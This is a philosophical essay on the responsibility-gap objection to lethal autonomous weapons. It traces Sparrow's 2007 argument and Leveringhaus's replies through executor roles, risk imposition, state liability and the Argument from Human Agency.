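# Alex Leveringhaus on responsibility gaps and lethal autonomous weapons

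## Sparrow's objection of 2007: no one can fairly be blamed

Alex Leveringhaus is a political philosopher who writes on the ethics of armed conflict, especially drones, robots and autonomous weapons. According to the University of Surrey's page *Dr Alex Leveringhaus*, he took his doctorate at the London School of Economics, held research posts at Oxford and Manchester, and joined Surrey in 2018. Robert Sparrow is a professor of philosophy at Monash University in Australia and, according to his own page, *Prof Robert Sparrow*, a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scholars who want limits on robot weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that it is unethical to send autonomous weapons to war because we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible when they kill wrongfully. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, answers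 that the people who deploy the weapon, or their states, are usually responsible, and that failing to find anyone responsible would not by itself show that the killing was impermissible.

### Weapons, operators and the rules of war

An autonomous weapon is one that, once programmed and activated, can find and attack targets without further human intervention. People still have a part in what it does because, as Leveringhaus points out, someone must give the weapon its mission, and its programming confines it to a category of target. If the category is enemy tanks, the weapon can attack only tanks, but it is hard to predict which tank it will attack, where or when. An automated weapon is more predictable, though Leveringhaus concedes that the boundary between automated and autonomous machines is fluid.

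Writers also classify these weapons by the operator's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person makes each decision to fire, as with a remotely piloted drone. With a human on the loop, the operator stands by and can override the weapon. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), cites Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. With humans out of the loop, no one plays any part once the weapon is deployed. Oimann points to one reported case, in which a United Nations panel of experts wrote that a Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to its operator.

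Governments define autonomous weapons differently. The United States Defense Department counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so long as it can select and engage targets without further input, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on wording that covers any combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), considers this wording a mixed success, partly because it is unclear which parts of a network of sensors and launchers belong to the weapon. These definitions all depend on what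 the operator does not do, but Sparrow's objection also requires that the machine, in some real sense, make the choice itself.

The objection also rests on just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when a war is justified and how people may fight it. *Jus in bello* is the part that covers conduct in war, including whom soldiers may attack. Its modern form goes back to Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Lazar (2017) sums up Walzer's rules in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*. Combatants may aim only at other combatants. Any unintended harm they cause to non-combatants must be proportionate to the military gain. Combatants who follow these rules fight permissibly, whatever their side is fighting for. Combatants are typically soldiers and non-combatants typically civilians, and philosophers often use the words interchangeably, although they are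 not exact equivalents (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to War*).

### Where the phrase "responsibility gap" comes from

Andreas Matthias coined the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), three years before Sparrow's article, and his opening examples are civilian. He starts from the principle that we may hold a person responsible only for what she controls, which requires that she know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary device specifies in the operating manual how it will behave, and whoever uses it within that specification takes over control and, with it, responsibility. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is therefore to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is.

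A machine that learns upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules of behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from video images which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another of his examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. A responsibility gap is a case like these in which a machine causes a wrongful harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone morally responsible for it.

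Matthias thought we could either give up such machines or face the responsibility gap, and he considered giving them up unrealistic. Oimann credits Sparrow with applying the idea to weapons, though Sparrow didn't use the phrase "responsibility gap". Unlike Matthias, Sparrow chose giving up the machines in the case of weapons.

### The argument of "Killer Robots"

Set out in steps, Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

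1. Fighting a just war requires that we can hold someone responsible, morally and legally, for the deaths it causes, and above all for the deaths of civilians.
2. When a weapon under the control of a sufficiently autonomous artificial intelligence commits an atrocity, it is unfair to hold its programmers responsible.
3. It is equally unfair to hold the commanding officer who ordered its use responsible.
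4. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
5. No other candidate remains, so the requirement goes unmet.
6. It is therefore unethical to deploy such weapons.

The conclusion follows only if the programmer, the officer and the machine are the only candidates for blame, which Sparrow assumes more than he argues. He is more careful about which weapons he means. In his view, cruise missiles and other "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of any long-range weapon. He is concerned with the machines that some writers on artificial intelligence were predicting, which would act on reasons, form and revise something like beliefs and desires, and learn from experience. He does not say that such machines will exist, but he takes the prediction seriously and asks what would follow. He answers that the more autonomous the machine, the weaker the case for blaming the people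 behind it.

In Sparrow's central example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine decided with full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences. It also had reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted to frighten the soldiers looking on, test its weapons, or avenge other robots.

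Sparrow's stipulation rules out a malfunction, which we could trace to negligent design or write off as an accident, and muddled orders, for which we could blame whoever gave them. In a note he adds that the machine need not represent its reasons to itself in these words. They are an observer's interpretation of the result of a calculation, and a weapon might arrive at that result from ordinary objectives, such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale. The note makes the case more believable but also weakens it somewhat. If objectives that people wrote into the machine lead it to kill prisoners, those people look more answerable than the talk of revenge suggests.

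One remedy would be to keep a human in the loop to approve every attack. Sparrow agrees that this avoids the problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts that it will last. Combat is becoming too fast for humans to make the decisions. The radio link to an operator is an obvious target for jamming. And once one country fields weapons that attack without approval, every other country has a strong incentive to follow. A version of the problem also remains when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may fire because a computer has used radar data to mark an aircraft as hostile. If the computer was wrong, it is not obvious that the pilot should be blamed.

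### Why someone must answer for the dead

The requirement that someone be answerable rests first on respect. If no one accepts responsibility for the decision to take an enemy's life, Sparrow writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds that the rules of *jus in bello* are addressed to persons, so the rule that soldiers must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets cannot apply unless we can say who is responsible for an attack. The requirement also has a practical basis. If courts cannot identify those responsible for war crimes, they cannot prosecute them, and armies will fight worse wars as a result. Sparrow returned to the foundations of *jus in bello* in a later article, *Robots and Respect* (2016).

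Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, especially in war, and that sometimes no one can justly be blamed for a death. He regards such cases as regrettable failures to live up to the principles of just war, but not as grounds for condemning the weapon involved. A weapon breaches the requirement only when its nature makes it "typically impossible" to identify the people responsible for the casualties or to hold them to account. He therefore has to show that normally no one can fairly be blamed for killings by robot aircraft, since a single such case would prove nothing against these aircraft in general.

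Sparrow thinks that anti-personnel mines and weapons of mass destruction fail this test because their users don't decide who dies. Yet he admits in a note that we readily blame whoever uses a weapon of mass destruction for all the deaths it causes, since the user could expect civilians to die and nobody else is a plausible culprit. With an autonomous weapon, he believes, the user may not be able to expect civilian deaths, and someone else may be a plausible culprit. The claim about expectation is open to doubt, because an officer who knows that a weapon behaves unpredictably has had some warning.

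### Programmer, officer, machine

Sparrow holds that programmers can fairly be blamed if they were negligent. But if they told the buyer openly that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle regardless. His deeper reason for not blaming programmers is that a machine that learns from its surroundings can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison rests on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, its actions are its own and no one else is responsible for them. In a note, Sparrow calls this an oversimplification, since others may share some responsibility for the circumstances in which an agent acts, or for helping it, but he maintains that the basic point survives. The note still leaves room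 to hold people responsible for creating the situation, even if they did not make the final choice.

The officer who orders the weapon into action seems a better candidate for blame, and here Sparrow makes a second concession that matters for Leveringhaus. An officer who orders a long-range artillery bombardment accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and he is still responsible for the decision to fire if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow grants that if autonomy meant only that no one can always predict what the weapon will do, using it may be close enough to firing artillery that the officer is responsible.

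Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons differ from merely unpredictable ones because they choose their targets. If autonomy were only unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be one that we could trust less to hit what we intend, whereas armies want "smart" weapons because they expect them to hit the right target more reliably. The officer's orders influence the weapon's choice without determining it, and Sparrow thinks that past some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for decisions he did not control. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it depends on the difference between a machine that is hard to predict and one that really chooses, and Sparrow says that the sense in which the machine "could" do otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious". A reader who doubts that this difference exists would have to treat the weapon as in the artillery case,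 where the officer is responsible.

Sparrow then considers the machine itself. On his account, to hold someone responsible is to treat them as a fit object of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. We might dock a robot's wages, confine it, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does. (He concedes that a theory on which punishment aims at reform might not require suffering.) We would also have to feel, if we later found that the robot was innocent, that we had done it a serious wrong. No existing or planned weapon comes near this standard. A machine that met it would be a moral person, which would defeat the purpose of building it. Armies want robots so that their own soldiers need not die, but these robots' deaths would matter as much as those of human soldiers.

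### Child soldiers and the middle region

Sparrow uses child soldiers to explain how a machine could be autonomous enough to relieve its commander of blame but not autonomous enough to take the blame itself. Child soldiers decide and act, so the adults who send them out do not fully control them. But children do not grasp the full moral meaning of what they do, so they lack full moral autonomy, the capacity to act for one's own reasons in the way that makes a person answerable. The adults lack full control even when a child is reliable. A child assassin may be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the child might still do something else, because any being that can act could do otherwise.

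Sparrow concludes that there is a region between tools and moral agents, with blurred boundaries on both sides. Tools can only be causes, so if anyone is responsible for what they bring about, it is the person who put them in place. Moral agents are persons, who answer for themselves and whom we can wrong. Sparrow finds it easy to imagine weapons entering the region between the two, but hard to imagine them becoming persons.

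An army could decree that the commanding officer is responsible for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow regards this as the only possible solution but thinks it unjust, because it exposes officers to punishment for acts they could not control. He therefore concludes that deploying the weapon is unfair either to the people it may kill, if no one is held responsible for their deaths, or to the officer who is held responsible.

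## From 2012: tracing responsibility to programmers, commanders and states

Leveringhaus's answer grew out of a question about soldiers who work alongside machines. In *War and computers* (2012), he asks how individuals can remain morally and legally responsible as computers take over more of the targeting. He starts from the trials of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. Since then, he writes, a soldier who pleads that he was following orders has had to show more than that someone with authority gave the order. He must also show that he judged the act permissible and that he could not have avoided carrying it out. Leveringhaus calls these conditions moral perception and moral choice.

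Matthias had also tied responsibility to knowledge and choice, but he held that a person can be blamed only if she had control. Under the Nuremberg standard, a soldier can be blamed unless he shows both that he saw nothing wrong and that he had no choice. This standard leaves fewer responsibility gaps because doubt counts against the soldier.

Automation can still give the operator excuses. If he sees the battlefield only through sensors and software, he may miss the one fact that would have given him reason not to fire, and a very fast machine may leave him no time to refuse. Leveringhaus thinks it would hardly be desirable if all we could say after a disaster was that "it was the computer that did it". This shows that the excuse would be unwelcome, not that it would be false, and he admits that nobody yet knows how the new technology affects human agency. In a later chapter on drones, he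 applies the two conditions to pilots and programmers and points out that both groups know the relevant rules, including the rule against programming a drone to attack civilian areas. This addresses deliberate abuse but not Sparrow's problem, in which an atrocity happens although nobody programmed it.

### The machine as executor

In *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, Leveringhaus (2013) introduces the term operational autonomy for a machine's capacity to carry out a task without help from an operator. By this definition, even a landmine is autonomous. Newer weapons differ because they are what he calls cognitive systems, which gather information about their surroundings, analyse it, decide how to proceed and act. Missile defences have traditionally sensed and fired by themselves, while people helped with the analysis and the decision.

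None of these abilities makes the machine a moral agent. Leveringhaus relies here on the philosopher Peter Strawson's account of "reactive attitudes", such as praise and blame, which we take towards people for what they do. We have no good reason to take them towards a device that people engineered for a particular job. Sparrow agrees that we cannot blame the robot, but he thinks this leaves a gap in responsibility that nobody else can fill. Leveringhaus never considers the robot a candidate for responsibility, and for him the moral question is whether people may use it to destroy certain targets.

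He adds that robots will not choose their targets in the sense that critics fear, because programmers will choose for them, just as superiors choose for soldiers under orders. An army that let its machines decide whom to fight would in effect have abolished itself. The comparison with soldiers helps him less than it seems to, however, because a soldier whose superiors chose his target is still responsible, under the Nuremberg standard, for how he carries out the attack. When a robot carries it out, no soldier has that responsibility.

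In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), which first appeared online in 2016, Leveringhaus stated the idea more precisely, arguing that these weapons are best seen as executors of targeting decisions made by their human programmers. CASTAC (2018), a blog on the anthropology of science and computing, credits him with a related distinction between executing a targeting decision and generating one. A machine that generated decisions would determine what its side should attack, while one that executes them looks for things that fit a description it has been given.

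In a 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus uses an imaginary programmer called Tam to describe the latitude that the executing machine still has. Tam makes the "macro-choice" by programming a weapon to find and kill enemy combatants. The weapon then attacks one combatant and not the two others nearby, which is a "micro-choice". Leveringhaus compares this with a soldier who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. We may never learn why the shell killed one man and not his neighbour, but we know who fired it and on whose orders. He uses the comparison to argue against the claim that death by machine violates a combatant's dignity, but it also clarifies what it means to call the machine an executor. If Tam's decision covered all three men, the weapon carries out that decision whichever of them it kills.

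The comparison works as long as the weapon follows its instructions. Suppose someone programs a weapon to destroy tanks and it attacks a school bus. Nobody decided that it should attack buses, so it was not executing a human decision. Attacks like this are the ones for which we want to find someone responsible. The executor thesis shows who is responsible when the weapon does what its programmers told it to do, but Leveringhaus needs a further argument for the other cases.

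Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers falls somewhere between the two. If the programmers programmed the aircraft to attack enemy soldiers and gave it no means of recognising a surrender, the attack fell within their instructions, and the fault is that those instructions were too broad. If they programmed it to spare soldiers who surrender and it bombed them anyway, the thesis does not help assign responsibility.

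### What "design for responsibility" concedes

Before he published the executor thesis, Leveringhaus had given governments and armies practical advice on keeping people responsible. *Robo-Wars*, a 2014 Oxford Martin School paper he wrote with the international lawyer Gilles Giacca, recommends that they "design for responsibility". Under this recommendation, it must be clear at all times who in the chain of command is responsible for the force a robot uses. It must also be clear who programmed the robot and why it acted as it did, so the paper suggests fitting "black boxes" that record its behaviour and would help to prosecute violations of the law of war. Operators should be able to override the robot at any stage, so the paper describes genuine out-of-the-loop weapons as "not desirable".

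This advice implies that responsibility gaps can arise in practice, and it addresses two causes. The first is missing evidence. Somebody may be to blame for a killing, but without a record investigators cannot find out who programmed the weapon or what it detected. A black box helps by keeping that record. The second is missing control, which recording cannot fix, because even a perfect record might show only that nobody could have prevented the attack.

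The override restores human control, which makes it fair to name a responsible officer in advance. Unlike Sparrow's officer, this officer could not complain of being punished for acts beyond his control. But the override has to work in practice, and in 2022 Leveringhaus conceded that an operator's real chance of overriding a weapon may be "vanishingly small". If so, punishing the named officer would again be unjust in Sparrow's view.

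In *Design for responsibility*, de Greef and Leveringhaus (2015) admit that an operator who hits the wrong target could claim that the technology kept relevant facts from him, and that advanced weapons may therefore weaken individual responsibility. They propose a partnership in which the operator and the machine each form a separate picture of the situation, so that the operator can check his own against the machine's. An explicit "working agreement" specifies which tasks he hands over, and he is responsible for its terms. Eight naval officers tried such agreements and liked them, especially for decisions under pressure. The trial shows that officers can find the arrangement workable, but with only eight participants it cannot show that they would notice a civilian they would otherwise have missed.

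The admission that gaps can arise probably does little damage to Leveringhaus's case against Sparrow. Sparrow condemns a weapon only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, and a gap that an army could have closed with a recorder, a clear order and a working override does not come from the weapon's nature. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". On that view, the people who left the gap open are to blame for it. This reply is harder to apply to a weapon with humans out of the loop, since an army cannot add an override without turning it into a different kind of weapon. De Greef and Leveringhaus argue that someone in the chain of command is responsible even for a drone in fully autonomous mode, because that person decided to deploy it.

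### Answering for a known risk

Why should the decision to deploy make someone responsible for an attack that he neither ordered nor foresaw? Leveringhaus (2016), in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, devotes a chapter to whether warfare without humans leads to warfare without responsibility. In his chapter of 2022, Leveringhaus cites pages 76 to 86 of the book when he objects that the idea of a responsibility gap lets deployers "off the hook far too easily". His reasons, as he gives them in 2022, come to this:

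1. The people who give an autonomous weapon its mission cannot know in advance that at a particular moment it will do a particular thing.
2. They do know that it is likely to behave in ways they have not foreseen, and that in extreme circumstances it may use force against the wrong target.
3. They choose to deploy it all the same.
4. They thereby impose a significant risk on everyone who may come into contact with the weapon, including non-combatants.
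5. It is therefore implausible that they bear no responsibility for the unforeseen damage it does.

In the first step, Leveringhaus grants Sparrow and Matthias that nobody can predict everything such a machine will do, then uses this fact, on which their arguments rest, against them. If everyone knows that the weapon is unpredictable, its unpredictability cannot surprise those who use it. The Nuremberg standard concerns knowledge and choice. Here the relevant knowledge is of the risk and the relevant choice is to deploy, so both are present before the weapon leaves its base.

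The move from the fourth step to the fifth is the least secure. Leveringhaus defends it by saying that to deny it "appears counterintuitive", not by deriving it from a theory of responsibility. Ordinary cases support him. For example, a man who lets a dog with a history of biting run loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though he didn't know which child it would bite. Sparrow's own concession about artillery has the same basis.

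Leveringhaus and Sparrow mean different people by "the programmer". In Sparrow's article, the programmers designed the machine and may have had no say in where the army sent it. In the 2022 chapter, the programmer deploys the weapon by giving it its mission parameters, and Leveringhaus puts those higher in the chain of command in the same position. The two philosophers therefore disagree less about designers than it first appears. Sparrow thinks that designers who disclose the weapon's faults pass responsibility on to its users, and Leveringhaus starts with the users. Leveringhaus's argument depends on that disclosure, because if a manufacturer hid the faults, the deployers would not know what risk they were imposing, and the blame would move back to the manufacturer.

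A deployer who cannot predict any single attack can still estimate the risk of a wrongful one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that on each mission a weapon has a 1-in-500 chance of attacking someone it should not, and that missions are independent. An officer who orders one mission accepts a 0.2 per cent risk of a wrongful attack. Over 200 missions, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.998^200), and over 1,000 missions it is about 86 per cent.

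Nobody can say which mission will go wrong or who will die. But the general who approves the whole campaign has much better grounds to expect a wrongful death than the officer who sends out one weapon on one afternoon. This supports Leveringhaus's decision to include people further up the chain of command, who are also the people best placed to change the policy. (The sum would come out differently if every weapon ran the same faulty software, because the wrongful attacks would then tend to come in clusters.)

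Suppose the manufacturer improves the weapon until the risk is one in a million per mission. The chance of a wrongful attack in 200 missions falls to about 0.02 per cent, and a commander might well be right to accept that risk. Leveringhaus allows for this by saying that imposing a risk may be reasonable or reckless. A commander who took a reasonable risk must still explain and justify the decision, but may deserve no blame if the justification is good. The argument is therefore strongest against people who deploy unreliable weapons. Sparrow had in mind weapons that armies value because they expect them to hit the right target. A rare wrongful killing by one of those weapons might leave us with someone who must answer questions but nobody we could fairly punish.

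### The state as last resort

Leveringhaus also addresses cases in which it is hard to hold any individual responsible. States fight most wars, he observes, and "the buck stops there". They have also paid for wrongful damage, as when the United States compensated Afghan civilians whose relatives died in its military operations.

The case he describes as the most notorious is that of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier in Afghanistan who left his base without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage. According to Leveringhaus, prosecutors later charged Bales with murdering seventeen Afghan civilians. Bales acted of his own will and outside the chain of command, yet the United States paid compensation to those affected. If a state compensates people harmed by a soldier who acted without orders, it has even less excuse for refusing to compensate people harmed by an autonomous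 weapon that it built or bought, programmed and deployed.

However, the case supports a narrower conclusion than Leveringhaus needs. Bales could be blamed and tried, so the payment did not have to replace individual responsibility. A government can also pay a bereaved family without admitting wrongdoing. Compensation gives the family money and perhaps some acknowledgement, but not a trial, which was part of what Sparrow wanted.

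It also requires the family to know which state to approach. In the same chapter, Leveringhaus warns that autonomous weapons suit covert missions because they can enter enemy territory undetected and need no further communication with an operator. A state that denies having sent the weapon will not pay for the harm the weapon caused. He acknowledges that state responsibility raises difficult issues but sets them aside, so this part of his answer is more a suggestion than a developed position. It is mainly useful for challenging Sparrow's list of candidates, which left out the state that employed the officer and acquired the machine.

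### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what kind of machine is in question. When Leveringhaus calls a weapon autonomous, he means that it has operational autonomy, which he contrasts with moral autonomy in a note to the 2022 chapter. He says these weapons are strictly speaking "heteronomous", or directed from outside themselves, because people have to program them. A weapon could cross an ocean and sink a submarine without help, and so be highly autonomous in his sense, without having any reasons of its own.

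Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame the people behind the weapons he describes because those weapons act on reasons. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), makes the general point that the gap is only as credible as the robot's autonomy is strong. It quotes the legal scholar Neha Jain, who defines a strongly autonomous robot as one that can act "for reasons that are internal to it" and in the light of its own experience. Sparrow's bomber meets this definition, but Leveringhaus sees no reason to think that the tank-hunting robots and radar-destroying aircraft he discusses do.

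Leveringhaus comments on this difference in the opening chapter of his book, calling Sparrow's robots "human but not quite". As he reads Sparrow, a weapon that does not come close to human agency raises no new philosophical question, because armies have used sophisticated algorithms since computers first appeared. Leveringhaus agrees that autonomous weapons lie on a continuum with existing precision-guided ones, but disagrees that this makes them uninteresting. He sets aside speculation about machines with superhuman intelligence to concentrate on what the military might actually use.

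Sparrow and Leveringhaus disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sparrow's concession about artillery covers weapons that are merely unpredictable, which are the kind Leveringhaus has in mind. Leveringhaus can therefore claim that Sparrow's objection, even if sound, does not apply to the weapons that armies are likely to have. Sparrow can reply that he was writing about machines that might come later.

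Even if we accept everything that Sparrow stipulates about the bomber that kills surrendering soldiers, Leveringhaus can begin by questioning whether the machine's reasons for killing them are its own. If the aircraft was only pursuing ordinary military objectives, as Sparrow's note allows, then the people who set those objectives told it what to achieve without telling it what it must never do, and we can hold them responsible for the omission.

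If the machine instead acts on reasons of its own, the bomber is not an executor, and Leveringhaus's account of autonomous weapons no longer describes it. His argument from risk can still apply, because it depends on what the deployers knew and chose, not on how the machine works inside. A commander who sends out a being that makes its own decisions, knowing that it may decide to kill prisoners, imposes a risk on those prisoners, just as a commander who sends out a device that may malfunction does. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers makes this easy to accept, since few people would excuse the adults who armed the children. Sparrow could still say that the commander is responsible for sending the bomber but not for the decision to kill the prisoners, a distinction that later critics of answers like Leveringhaus's have pressed.

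## 2016 to 2022: why the objection does not settle the case

Suppose Sparrow is right that the commander is responsible for sending the bomber and that nobody is responsible for killing the prisoners. Showing that the army was wrong to use the aircraft requires a further premise. Sparrow's is that a just war permits killing only if someone can be held responsible for it. In his 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus gives two reasons to doubt that a responsibility gap matters so much, and neither depends on his argument about who is to blame.

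### Responsibility before and after an attack

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and open to blame or punishment, for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility means having the duty to supervise, control or care for something from now on. A lifeguard starting a shift has forward-looking responsibility for the swimmers. If a swimmer drowns while the lifeguard is looking at his phone, he has backward-looking responsibility for the death.

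Leveringhaus points out that Sparrow's objection concerns only blame after the event. He tentatively suggests that having no one to blame may be necessary for a responsibility gap but not sufficient, because someone might still have forward-looking responsibility for the weapon.

This may be correct about the phrase "responsibility gap", but Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on the phrase. He wants someone to answer for the deaths out of respect for the dead, because of what their relatives are entitled to know, and so that war crimes can be prosecuted. These reasons all concern deaths that have already happened, so appointing an officer to watch the weapon in future doesn't address them.

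Forward-looking responsibility helps more if it was in place before the attack. We blame the lifeguard because he neglected his job, and we could blame a negligent supervisor of a weapon in the same way, but then there would be no responsibility gap to excuse. Forward-looking responsibility also requires somebody who is able to supervise, which is why Leveringhaus himself says that it suits weapons with a human on the loop better than those with humans out of the loop. People can still test an out-of-the-loop weapon before launch, choose where it operates, and ground the rest of the fleet if it kills the wrong people, but none of this gives them control over the attack itself.

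Even a human on the loop, whose duty is to supervise the weapon and intervene if necessary, may be unable to do so. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who believes that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, has designed a "responsibility advisor" that makes operators accept responsibility by entering their name and duty number. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2022) doubts that this is enough. She argues in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* that an operator may know only what the system reports, and is unlikely to stay attentive for long periods and then intervene within seconds.

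### Agent-centred and target-centred views of killing

Leveringhaus's other argument is about what makes a killing permissible. On an agent-centred view, which he traces to the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, it depends on the killer's intentions. On a target-centred view, it depends on whether the person killed was liable to attack because they were responsible for an unjust threat to others. On the target-centred view, someone we could not hold responsible may still kill permissibly, as long as the target is liable.

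If a five-year-old picks up a dropped pistol and shoots a gunman who is firing into a crowd, we cannot hold the child responsible as we would an adult, but the shooting does not wrong the gunman. If that is right, a killing can be permissible even if nobody is responsible for it, and Sparrow's condition is too strong as a rule for every death in war.

The example works only because the gunman is liable to be killed. The soldiers in Sparrow's story have laid down their weapons and threaten no one, so they are not liable, and neither are civilians. On a target-centred view, killing any of them is wrong, whoever or whatever does it. Leveringhaus's argument therefore applies to the killings that needed the least defence, but not to those that raise Sparrow's worry most strongly.

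The argument may not cover every enemy soldier either. If only people who pose an unjust threat are liable to attack, soldiers defending their country against an aggressor are not, and the argument works only for the side that is in the right. Leveringhaus avoids this problem by adopting Walzer's rule that combatants on both sides are legitimate targets, though he notes that some theorists want to replace it.

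A purely target-centred view seems to forbid killing civilians even as a side effect of an attack on a legitimate target, because they are not liable. Walzer permits it on conditions that Leveringhaus lists in the same chapter: the attackers must foresee the harm without intending it or using it as a means, the harm must be proportionate, and the attackers must take "due care". Intention and care are facts about the attackers, so anyone who accepts Walzer's conditions has to consider the attackers as well as the targets.

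Misselhorn offers a reason to want a responsible person even when the target is liable. A soldier who may kill is not obliged to, so someone has to decide to do it, and that person must answer for the decision because he could have decided not to. Leveringhaus could agree and say that the deployer is the responsible person, but he would then be relying on the deployer's responsibility rather than on the target's status.

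### The Argument from Human Agency

Leveringhaus doesn't conclude that autonomous weapons are harmless. In his 2016 book and in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* he develops an objection of his own, the Argument from Human Agency. In outline:

1. A soldier with a legitimate target in his sights can still decline to fire, out of pity, empathy or mercy, and soldiers often have.
2. This freedom has moral value, even though the enemy has no right to be spared.
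3. Once an army deploys a weapon with humans out of the loop, nobody can revise the decision to kill.
4. Something of moral value is therefore lost, even if every killing is permissible.

Leveringhaus grants that the weapon has "artificial agency", since it responds to its surroundings and changes them. But he says it lacks "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target", a phrase from the article that Cantrell quotes in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). Misselhorn recounts an example that Leveringhaus borrows from Walzer, of an enemy soldier caught naked. The soldier is a legitimate target, but a human who sees him may not see him as an enemy and so may hold fire, while the machine would shoot.

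This objection applies where Sparrow's is weakest. A soldier who spares prisoners only does what the rules require, but a soldier who spares the naked man does something good that no rule requires. Leveringhaus thinks just war theory overlooks such acts because it puts so much weight on rights.

Modern weapons had already put soldiers at a distance from the people they kill. During NATO's war in Kosovo, bomber pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. Leveringhaus replies that a pilot must still decide to press the button. He also accepts that his argument makes many established weapons more troubling than people assume. The difference seems to be how long a weapon is beyond recall. A mortar shell is beyond recall for seconds, but an autonomous submarine could be for weeks, and in that time its targets might surrender or the war might end.

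Leveringhaus concedes that other goods can outweigh the loss, because his argument doesn't claim that the weapon violates anyone's rights. By contrast, someone who thought that death by machine violated human dignity would normally refuse to trade that dignity for lives saved. Leveringhaus's argument "merely tries to raise the justificatory bar", and the weapons' defenders have to clear it. He doesn't say how high the bar is. If autonomous weapons cut the civilian deaths in a campaign from 100 to 10, most people would probably think the loss worth bearing, but a cut from 100 to 98 is much harder to judge.

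### Duties to kill and programmed mercy

Misselhorn compares Sparrow's argument and Leveringhaus's with one of her own, the argument from moral duty. She objects to Leveringhaus's argument because the freedom to do otherwise, in her view, has no value when a person has a strict duty to act. Leveringhaus discusses a bank robber who has taken a hostage, and treats killing the robber as self-defence extended to another person. Misselhorn thinks defending another person differs from defending oneself, because a person may choose to be killed rather than kill an attacker, but it is less clear that they may let the attacker kill a hostage.

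Misselhorn argues that soldiers have no duty to kill. If they had one, mercy would be misplaced. Arkin seems to derive such a duty from cases in which a killing is both permissible and militarily necessary, but his scale of necessity has five degrees, and Misselhorn holds that a duty cannot come in degrees. Firing on a single convoy is also unlikely to decide a war. She concludes that the Argument from Human Agency stands because there is no duty to kill, and that her own argument provides its foundation.

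She may be too quick to rule out duties to kill. Soldiers who come upon a militia shooting villagers are in much the same position as someone who could save the hostage. If they can stop the massacre only by killing, they would fail the villagers by holding fire out of pity for the gunmen. Leveringhaus's argument has little force in such cases, though few attacks on tanks or radar stations are like this.

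Cantrell, in a master's thesis at Georgia State University, suggests that engineers could build mercy into the machine by programming it to evade or capture enemies by default and to kill only when its rules required it. He adds that human soldiers have not shown much mercy on a large scale. Leveringhaus could answer that a rule written months earlier, by someone who has never seen the enemy soldier, is not mercy towards him. But the enemy soldier might not care about the difference, and since Leveringhaus permits trade-offs, a machine that reliably spared many more people than soldiers do would come close to meeting his standard.

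Cantrell also rejects the idea that a death in war must be dignified, given how people die from bombs and machine guns. That criticism does not apply to Leveringhaus's 2022 version of the argument, which he said did not depend on dignity. In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) also oppose autonomous weapons, even assuming they follow the rules of combat better than humans, so scholars are still making this general kind of objection.

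### The charge of recklessness

The Argument from Human Agency imagines a machine that can reliably tell combatants from non-combatants. Leveringhaus calls this an idealisation, and in the last part of the 2022 chapter he drops it. He turns to weapons that he expects armies to build, such as a submarine that hunts submarines or a robot that destroys tanks. Nobody would program these to attack people, but they could kill bystanders. He argues that:

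1. Autonomous weapons deliver heavy force, and their behaviour is to some extent unpredictable.
2. The people who deploy them know this.
3. States have mostly been fighting in places where such a weapon could easily harm civilians.
4. If the weapon goes wrong, nobody has a dependable way to regain control of it.
5. Deploying it is therefore, with few exceptions, reckless.

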